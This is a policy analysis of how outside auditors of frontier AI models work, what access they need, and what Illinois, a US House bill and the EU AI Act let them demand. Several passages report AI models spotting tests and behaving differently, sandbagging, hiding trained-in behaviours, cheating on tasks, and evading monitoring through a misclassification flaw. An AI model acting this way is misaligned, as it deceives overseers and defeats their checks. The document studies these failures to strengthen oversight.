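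An adequacy assessor would probably report a serious deficiency. Textbook questions measure whether a model remembers facts, while the danger is that it could guide someone through steps that books don't explain. The test also fits the legal definition of the risk poorly, because both Illinois and the July bill exclude information that people can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Northmoor has given no reason for choosing 95 as the threshold. The assessor might recommend longer, more realistic problems, with specialists judging the answers, and further tests with the safeguards switched off. (Northmoor is too small for the July bill to require this assessment, so it would have to request one.) Under the bill's definition, the assessor would also have to decide whether the weak test left the model's risks greater than its benefits, which a bad test alone does not establish.

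Someone who tested the model directly might find that it gives substantial help with a biological weapon, in which case Northmoor would have a clean compliance report for a dangerous product. If the tests showed that the model gives little help, this release would be safe, but the framework would still be deficient because next year's model could be far more capable and still score 88.

Even so, the compliance audit would have some value. Unless the details were redacted, outside biologists would learn from the auditor's report that Northmoor had relied on 100 textbook questions. They could then criticise the test, which they could not do if they knew only that the model had "passed a biological safety evaluation".

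### What "generally accepted auditing standards" means for AI

The Illinois Act takes this phrase from American accounting, where it refers to an established set of rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence, documenting the work and wording the opinion. Much of this would be useful to an AI auditor. But the rules were written for financial statements, so they don't specify how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough.

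An AI compliance auditor checks a developer against a framework the developer wrote itself, instead of outside rules like those used in accounting. There are some standards specific to AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. An auditor can use it to check that a company assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly, but it contains no rule for what score on a biology test should stop a release.

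Gaps like these affect ordinary decisions. Suppose Northmoor updated its model 60 times last year and failed to test one of the versions. An auditor who examined all 60 would find the failure, while one who picked six at random would have a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Because the field has no settled rules, both could call their approach good practice. Illinois requires the auditor to describe its method and the information it reviewed, so a careful reader could at least see that the second auditor had checked only six versions.

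The sponsors of the July federal bill seem to have noticed the difficulty, because their compliance clause refers to generally accepted auditing "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" and leaves out the word "standards". An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2615* (2025), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary guidelines for checks of AI systems by their developers and by outsiders. Congress has not passed that bill.

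Auditors also need records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Northmoor's first auditor caught the missed test because the logs were dated. Without logs, an auditor who arrived nine months later might have had only employees' memories to rely on. Illinois requires developers to keep the audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but it does not specify which test records they must create. A standard could specify that missing records count against the company. Without one, some auditors might report a failure to comply, while others might report only that they could not tell whether the company had complied.

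### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels do not indicate which question the auditor asked, so a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment could both be at AAL-1.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor could conclude that Northmoor's documents show a test of the released version, and perhaps that its own short test gave similar results. If Northmoor had run a second test with worse results and left it out of the file, the auditor would probably not find out.

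At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less on trust. It could compare Northmoor's summary with the raw logs and question the staff who ran the test. It could then conclude that the company's records and employees support the claim. Such an audit should uncover many honest mistakes and careless omissions, but employees who had agreed to falsify the logs might still go undetected.

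The higher levels move from a single visit towards continuous checking. An AAL-3 audit could give more confidence that safeguards were still working after the auditor left. AAL-4 is the only level meant to rule out serious deception by the company, and its conclusions might be reliable enough for rival governments to base a treaty on them. Nobody can yet perform an audit at either level, so a company could not comply with a law that required one today.

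Illinois does not specify a level, so audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 could presumably both satisfy the Act. The level matters most when the auditor finds no problems. A missed test is a valid finding at either level, but readers learn much less from a clean report at AAL-1 than from one at AAL-2.

### Why tests are hard to interpret

Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than any law can. He sees this as a reason to have competing verifiers instead of fixed rules. But the verifiers would face the same measurement problems, which are greatest when an auditor has to judge the model itself.

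Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test but comply with some in ordinary use. Testers can make their tests look more like real use, and they may learn more by examining the model's internals if they have access. Neither method can yet guarantee that good behaviour in a test will continue afterwards.

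Not finding a dangerous ability is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. Testers may have used the wrong instructions or given up too early, while the model's users will have months to try other approaches. Rare failures are particularly easy to miss. If a safeguard holds through 1,000 independent attempts to break it, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. With a million similar attempts a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures.

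It is also hard to tell how much real harm a test result implies. A model that answers expert questions may not enable an untrained person to do what an expert can. Researchers can study this by giving the same task to people with and without the model, but such studies are slow and expensive, and a newer model may replace the one being studied before the work is finished.

Changes made after the audit, such as further fine-tuning or connecting the model to new software tools, may also weaken a safeguard. In Illinois, an auditor might not look at the new version until the following year. Under the July federal bill, an IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining that a change had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The seven days would start only with that determination, so a change by Northmoor's engineers could go unreported for months if nobody told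 the IVO about it. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification.

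## How much access an auditor needs

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Three dates from the company's records were enough to reveal Northmoor's missed test. An assessor deciding whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen may need several weeks with a version that has no safeguards, as well as access to the model's internals.

### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. The auditor can run a set of test questions, try prompts meant to get past the model's refusals and count how often they work. But if Northmoor's model refuses 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the information, has it but refuses to give it, or has its answers blocked by a separate filter.

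Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or less-restricted versions of the model. Northmoor might provide a version not trained to refuse requests, or show the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. It might also reveal the probability the model gives to each possible next word. An auditor who sees these probabilities can estimate how likely a rare answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Grey-box access helps auditors distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards let through. They may still miss an ability that appears only after further training.

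White-box access lets the auditor inspect or modify the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it still refuses afterwards. The auditor would not learn from this whether Northmoor ran its promised test or who approved the release.

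Answering those questions requires outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. This is the most useful kind of access for a compliance audit. However, an auditor who has only this access can end up with a well-documented account that doesn't match how the model behaves.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, and most later work on audit access starts from that argument. When they wrote, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model had relied on black-box access and, at most, a few documents. They worried that this practice would become a legal standard, and noted that Google had lobbied the European Union in 2021 against giving auditors direct access to source code.

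Their main objection is that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. Auditors therefore have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers, such as a backdoor, a hidden phrase that someone planted in the training data to make the model misbehave. Black-box results also depend on the auditor's choice of questions, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

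With black-box access, an auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter catches all of Northmoor's dangerous answers, the auditor can't tell how the model would behave without it, which matters if a thief copies the weights but not the filter. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models often give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer.

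The evidence that Casper and colleagues cite is strongest for attacks and fine-tuning. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them with full access to an open-weight model, then trying them on the closed models. Many of these attacks look like gibberish, so a person typing ordinary requests would be very unlikely to find them. Other researchers showed that fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of its safety training. For outside-the-box access, Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier checks had missed.

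The evidence for looking inside a model to understand its reasoning was weaker. The paper gives the example of testing whether a model flatters users by echoing their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, finding that the model's internals did not distinguish conservative from liberal users would be much better evidence that it does not tailor its answers to their politics. But researchers had thoroughly explained models' inner workings only for simple tasks, and the paper acknowledges that applying such methods to large models was an unsolved problem.

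Casper and colleagues call black-box tests useful, and say that even white-box and outside-the-box access together do not guarantee a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because a model's outputs are more direct evidence of what it does than documents describing it, and the same tests work whatever the model's design. The paper also considers black-box results faithful to how a system would behave in practice, which is harder to accept now that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

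### What later research has confirmed and changed

Later experiments support giving auditors the power to modify a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), researchers attacked models that had undergone safety training, both through their inputs and by altering their weights or activations. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. An auditor who tampers with a model may therefore learn how well it would resist input attacks that nobody has tried yet, even if its users can only type into a chat window.

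Tools that read a model's internals have a less encouraging record. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each version with various tools and made ten guesses about what was hidden. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which needed no access to internals. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

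White-box tools did worse overall. They helped on the easier targets, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but not on the harder ones. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping, because the investigator ignored the evidence, could not distinguish it from noise or did not form a useful hypothesis from it.

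These results don't show that customer-level access is enough. Public chat services usually don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply or give it raw text to continue, so an auditor would need the developer's help to use the best tools in the study. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human specialists might learn more from the internals of the model being audited.

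*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In this experiment, a team of auditors had to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when, unlike a real auditor, they already knew which models were sandbagging.

When an auditor gets access can matter as much as what kind of access they get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model, in which signs that the model knew it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Other research suggests that scheming, in which a model pretends to follow instructions while pursuing a different goal, can increase during training and then disappear from view. An auditor who sees only the finished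 model could miss scheming, while one with copies saved during training could look for when it began.

Research since 2024 makes a stronger case for giving auditors versions of a model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it, and copies saved during training than for letting them interpret its internals. A law that guaranteed auditors only "the weights" could leave out some of what they would use most.

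### The AL1 to AL3 taxonomy

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make the word more precise in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

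Charnock and colleagues' scale for model access runs from no access before release through black-box and grey-box to white-box, but its boundaries differ from those other researchers use. They count access to an unguarded version or a raw chain of thought as black-box, because the evaluator still only reads text. They put most fine-tuning under grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box technique. Two honest auditors could therefore use different names for the same access, which is a good reason for a law or contract to list the permitted methods.

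Information covers the developer's training data, deployment plans, internal tests and safeguards. Disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. On internal tests, for example, Northmoor could state that its results do not contradict the auditor's (minimal), describe its methods and sample sizes (substantial), or hand over full reports and transcripts (comprehensive).

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to the January paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

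More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples, which saves time. But an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of documents, and full knowledge of the training data may not reveal a backdoor that white-box methods would find.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives and are separate from the AI Assurance Levels.

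| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including unguarded versions, copies from training, raw chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, probabilities and filter responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning methods and direct access to filters |
| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, and fairly detailed facts about safeguards | AL1 plus test methods and settings for tools and data access | AL2 plus a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
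| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching phrase in the EU code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The code uses "best practice" for what developers generally accept, "the state of the art" for the forefront of research and governance, and "more innovative" for anything beyond that. The January paper matches AL1 to best practice partly because leading developers already offer black-box access before release. Another reason is that signatories must let outsiders study the least-restricted versions of a model after release, and doing so earlier should be about as safe. AL2 counts as the state of the art because developers have provided all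 its main elements before, though not necessarily together. AL3 counts as more innovative because the paper found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this mapping is one reading of an ambiguous document, and that using best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. AL1 is also stricter than common practice on time. The paper reports that evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week.

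The levels suit evaluations of dangerous capabilities better than compliance audits. Even AL3, the highest level, does not list release approvals or staff interviews, so an evaluator with that access could miss that Northmoor released an untested version.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and black-box audits detect half of the flawed ones. The auditors report five models and clear the other 95. Five of those 95 are flawed, so a model that passes still has about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous.

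If deeper access lets the auditors detect nine flawed models in ten, they clear 91 models, of which one is flawed. The chance after a clean result is then about 1.1%. In general, it is

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

where p is the chance of a flaw before the audit and d is the share of flawed models that the audit detects.

The calculation assumes that a model either has the flaw or doesn't, that the auditor never raises a false alarm, that the developer hasn't altered the evidence, and that the released model is the one the auditor examined. The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for frontier models. A rate of one half may even be too high for ordinary chat, given the 35.5% success rate in AuditBench. If a real audit had that success rate, the remaining risk would be about 6.7%. Unlike a real auditor, the AuditBench investigator also knew that every model had something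 hidden in it.

False alarms change these figures only slightly. If the auditors wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, the remaining risks would be 5.8% and 1.2%. The greater harm would be to the developers of the nine sound models wrongly flagged.

The starting risk matters much more. If 40 models in 100 were flawed, a model that passed the weaker audit would still have a 25% chance of being flawed, compared with about 6% for one that passed the stronger audit. Deeper access is therefore most valuable for models that people already have reason to worry about.

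If a second auditor also detects half of all flawed models and its misses are unrelated to the first auditor's, two clean results reduce the risk to about 2.7%. But if both auditors send similar questions to the same chat interface, they may miss the same five models, and the second audit would then leave the risk at 5.3%.

### What deeper access costs

Deeper access is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it risks causing. In the example, auditors with deeper access miss four fewer flawed models per 100 audits. If each of those models would have caused $1 billion of harm, and developers fix every flaw that auditors find, deeper access prevents an average of $40 million of harm per audit. Suppose it also creates some chance that a thief steals the weights and does $10 billion of harm. Ignoring other costs, deeper access would still be worthwhile if that chance were below 0.4% per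 audit.

Even if an auditor never holds a copy of the weights, thieves can use the auditor's stolen login details to reach the developer's systems. Some data that looks harmless also reveals secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used the probabilities a model assigned to words to work out details of its architecture. Malicious people could also do harm with a model that has no safeguards, or with a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

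Trade secrets are harder to contain because auditors can't forget what they have learned. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally pass one developer's training method to another. Developers may also fear that a court could order the disclosure of an AI auditor's files, since a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

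Hosting an audit also takes work. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support", according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter who seemed to know the arrangement said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep a test model running, and that the contacts at both organizations kept changing. An evaluation of 20 working days takes four weeks, and if the developer keeps improving the model during that time, the auditor may describe a version that nobody will use.

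### Ways to reduce the risks

Secure remote access can keep the weights on the developer's servers. The auditor submits an analysis, and the developer's system runs it on the model and returns only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the model. In one variant, the auditor develops the analysis on a mock model before the developer runs it on the real one. These systems are difficult to design because every useful output may leak a little information about the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that the privacy technology these systems use still needs to become more efficient at large-scale computation.

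On-site review avoids sending login details over the internet, and it has many precedents. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away. An AI developer could likewise supply auditors with laptops, log what they open and keep them away from unrelated projects.

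Visiting auditors may still overhear confidential information. Charnock and colleagues note in their September paper on embedded assessments that employees may say more in casual conversation than through official channels. Such conversations put the developer's secrets at risk, but they are also one of the best reasons for an auditor to be on site. An escort who sits in on every conversation to protect secrets could also stop employees from mentioning a problem.

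Confidentiality terms deal with what auditors do after they leave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A contract can also bar auditors from joining a competitor for a period, as US law bars some senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they have supervised. An auditor bound by such a rule might be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

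Staged access limits the danger and the work. An auditor could start with documents and black-box tests, and get fine-tuning or white-box access if the results were concerning or the model was much more capable than the last. But a model good at hiding an ability would pass the early tests, so the auditor would never reach the later stages. A few deeper checks at random could reduce that problem. To save staff time, the September paper suggests standard contracts and a single employee to coordinate the visit.

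### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators have usually had more access than customers but much less than employees. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards show that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Government testers have had some of the deepest access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes details such as the design of their filters, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned.

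Evaluators need no permission to use white-box methods on open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations from 2025 and 2026, eight of which involved the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But downloading the weights does not reveal how a company tested a model or what its staff knew.

METR (2026) had fairly generous access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026. It received API access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, along with answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's practices. This is more than black-box access in the usual sense, but the model access would be classed as AL1 under the January taxonomy.

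Even with this access, METR could not measure the model's abilities reliably. It estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR found OpenAI's openness about the model's misbehaviour reassuring, but warned that if future models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to evade detection. It said a traditional evaluation before release could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

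Two on-site assessments in 2026 went further. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one software setting caused Anthropic to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Ordinary tests of the model would have been very unlikely to reveal it.

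The other took place at OpenAI after its models hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August, instead of the two days OpenAI had planned. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied more records, for a total of about 1,300. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding.

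The investigators also checked whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages the agents had exchanged at random and looking for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A compliance auditor could use the same method, for example by picking releases at random and asking for the test log of each.

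But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The team spoke to nine researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, or search the company's infrastructure directly. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. There was far too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits on AI agents that did much of the analysis. METR warns that those agents were often unreliable.

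An auditor with access only to documents can also reach a verdict the company doesn't want. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for a review of its February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

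Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have since promised to give independent evaluators access much like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend in September's paper that evaluators see what employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and that a developer explain any refusal. They also want the assessments to be continuous, because monitoring systems change too quickly for occasional visits. An evaluator relying on a voluntary promise can report a refusal if the contract allows it, but needs legal backing to make the developer hand anything over.

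## Which legal instruments can compel access

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised evaluators access much like that of employees, but either company could withdraw its promise at any time. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups such as Consumer Reports complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to require independent audits.

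The White House accord has the same weakness. Six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify what they may see, so each auditor's access will depend on its contract.

A law can give a right of access to an auditor hired by the developer, a verifier licensed by the government, a regulator, or an evaluator working inside the company. The right is worth little if the developer can decide what the outsider needs or can refuse without consequence.

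### The hired auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in their published frameworks. Without the unredacted versions, Northmoor's auditor could not check whether the company had kept any promises in the redacted passages.

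The Act does not define "materials", and the clause does not name the model, the company's computer systems or its staff. There is a good case that the word covers only documents and data. The Act uses it for things that a company publishes and that an auditor might take notes on, and a clause on public records groups it with "work papers, notes, or derivative documents". The auditor's task also supports this reading, because an auditor checking whether Northmoor ran a test on the version it released needs the logs, not the model.

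But weights are a file that someone could copy or remove like any other, and the auditor may sometimes need to use the model. The section that the auditor checks forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Northmoor publishes a score of 88 out of 100 on its biology test, and the auditor suspects that somebody edited the logs. The simplest check is to put the same 100 questions to the model, which requires only black-box access to the tested version. An auditor could probably justify that request. Fine-tuning the model to see whether the safeguards survive would be much harder to justify, because the Illinois audit does not cover whether the safeguards are strong.

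The answer could change if Northmoor promised in its framework that its safeguards would withstand fine-tuning. The auditor could then argue that checking the promise required the same experiment. If Northmoor deleted the promise, the auditor would lose that argument, so a developer in Illinois can narrow its auditor's access by promising less.

A more practical worry is whether the auditor can interview senior staff. The auditor has to assess whether they have real authority over safety, which is hard to judge from an organisation chart. Northmoor might let its head of safety answer questions, but the clause does not clearly oblige it to. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly requires large online platforms to answer their auditors' oral questions.

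Illinois also lets the developer impose security protocols to protect its secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The Act does not require these restrictions to be proportionate, so Northmoor could presumably forbid notes on a routine approval form as well as on its plans for protecting the weights.

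A complete ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Auditors have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require them to document their evidence. The public-records clause is also written on the assumption that auditors will produce notes and work papers. An auditor who checked 60 versions of a model from memory could easily confuse two dates, and nobody could later check the work. A sensible compromise would be to let the auditor take notes that stay in a locked room at Northmoor.

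If Northmoor refuses a request, the auditor cannot go to court, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but it does not have to list what the company withheld. The auditor could include such a list unless the company's confidentiality terms prevented it. Without one, the attorney general might have to infer a refusal from a gap in the auditor's description.

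Massachusetts may compel access to the model more directly. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Evaluators can't test a model without using it, so the provision implies at least black-box access, but it would not by itself guarantee access to a version without safeguards. The provision is in the Senate version of an economic development bill but not the House version, and it will lapse unless both chambers agree on it by 5 January.

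### The licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has separate access clauses for two kinds of outsider. The first covers the compliance auditor that every large developer would have to hire. It would give this auditor "timely" access to materials, records, personnel, systems and all other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Northmoor's auditor could interview the manager who approved a release and look at the software that was supposed to block it.

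"Systems" most naturally means the company's computer systems, but it could include the model. The phrase "all other information" makes the distinction less important than in Illinois. The auditor would still have to show that access was necessary for a compliance audit, and the developer could impose the same restrictions on notes, copying and removal.

The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the section that contains this clause, and counts each day as a separate violation. A developer that kept its auditor out for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to open its records.

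The clause for licensed verifiers, or IVOs, is stricter with the developer. A very large developer would have to give its IVO access on request to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. The developer's security terms would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In American law, that phrase usually means a restriction must go little further than its purpose requires. For example, a developer might forbid the IVO from taking notes on five pages that describe a new training method, but it would struggle to justify extending the ban to the document's other 500 pages.

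Under the bill, compliance auditors would have to accept restrictions that protect cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the IVO clause does not list those purposes. A developer could still protect model weights because they are a trade secret. If a model produced instructions for making a pathogen during a test, however, those instructions would be dangerous without being a trade secret. The Commerce Department could close this gap in the rules it would have to write on handling sensitive information.

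An IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its assessment report, and send the report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove that description before the department saw it. If three IVOs reported that different companies had refused them model versions without safeguards, officials would learn where the access clause was failing.

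The licensing process could settle in advance much of the argument over what access an IVO needs. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan of the tests, technologies and methods it meant to use, and the department would have to find every element adequate. If an approved plan included fine-tuning, a developer could hardly argue that fine-tuning was unnecessary. The IVO would also have a reason to insist on the access its plan required, because the department could revoke its licence for departing from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work.

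It is less clear whether a specialist brought in by an IVO would also have a right of access. A subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on all its obligations, including confidentiality, but the bill does not expressly give the subcontractor the IVO's right of access. A developer might cite that omission to keep out a particular team of biologists, although the phrase "stand in the place of" supports letting them in.

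These clauses come from the July text. Access would matter even more under Trahan's revised bill because, without binding federal standards, IVOs would have to judge for themselves what was safe from whatever evidence they could get.

### The European Commission's power to open a model

The European Commission has the most powerful right of access currently in force. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows it to require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges the developer to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. If this information is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to examine the model itself.

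Suppose Northmoor sells its model in Europe, and the European Commission doubts the company's claim that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The Commission's AI Office might begin with a "structured dialogue" about Northmoor's internal tests and safeguards. If it still had doubts, it would have to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating the model (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission would then send Northmoor a request for access, stating its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

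Article 92 refers only to programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so until this summer developers could argue about what "access" meant. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires each access decision to state the technical means, tools and components that the developer must provide. These can include internal access, source code, the weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model, which would cover reading and changing activations.

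The regulation allows the Commission to demand up to "all levels of access granted to employees" from any developer of a general-purpose model, whether or not the developer has promised anything.

The Commission can demand only access that is appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It could easily justify asking for a version of the model without safeguards to investigate the doubt about pathogens, but not for the source code of Northmoor's billing system. The regulation does not name versions without safeguards, or copies saved during training, but its list is open-ended.

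An evaluation can fail if access is too slow. Sending 100,000 prompts takes about a week at ten a minute, but less than two hours at 1,000 a minute. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for performance, delay and throughput. More generally, developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might train the model on them. But if someone stole an evaluator's login details while logging was off, Northmoor might not find out until the thief had copied the model's weights. The regulation limits the order to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so Northmoor could at least ask to keep a record of large file transfers.

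The Commission may choose independent experts through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel that advises it on AI. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and review the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification could rule out the evaluators who know frontier models best, since they have probably signed at least a confidentiality agreement.

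Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout. Northmoor could object to an expert but could not veto one. The Commission could end an appointment over such an objection only if the company's evidence proved "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert did not meet the criteria.

A refusal can cost the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue and about $18 million for Northmoor.

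Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission search offices or compel employees to give interviews. It can send Northmoor written questions about who approved a release, but it can't make the manager sit for an interview. The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to announce a request for access, so it could make one without the public knowing.

### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice covers evaluators that developers choose. Appendix 3.4 describes the resources that any evaluation team, including the developer's own, should have. Signatories commit to provide adequate access to the model, which may include activations, probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, and enough time, computing power and engineering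 support.

Most of this applies only "as appropriate", and a signatory can take security into account when deciding how much access to give each team. It could give its own staff the activations and an outside team only a chat interface, and argue that both arrangements were adequate. The 20 business days are also only an example.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories commit to using outside evaluators unless one of two exemptions applies. The first, for models similar to a safe predecessor, will often cover minor updates, but a developer releasing its most capable model yet should find it hard to use. The second covers a failed search for evaluators. The signatory must have searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

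A developer could abuse the exemption for failed searches by offering terms so poor that no qualified evaluator would accept them. If Northmoor advertised five days of chat access and a small fee, it might well receive no applications. It would have to explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluators, and the office could ask to see the advertisement. The evaluators who had turned the work down could not enforce the code themselves.

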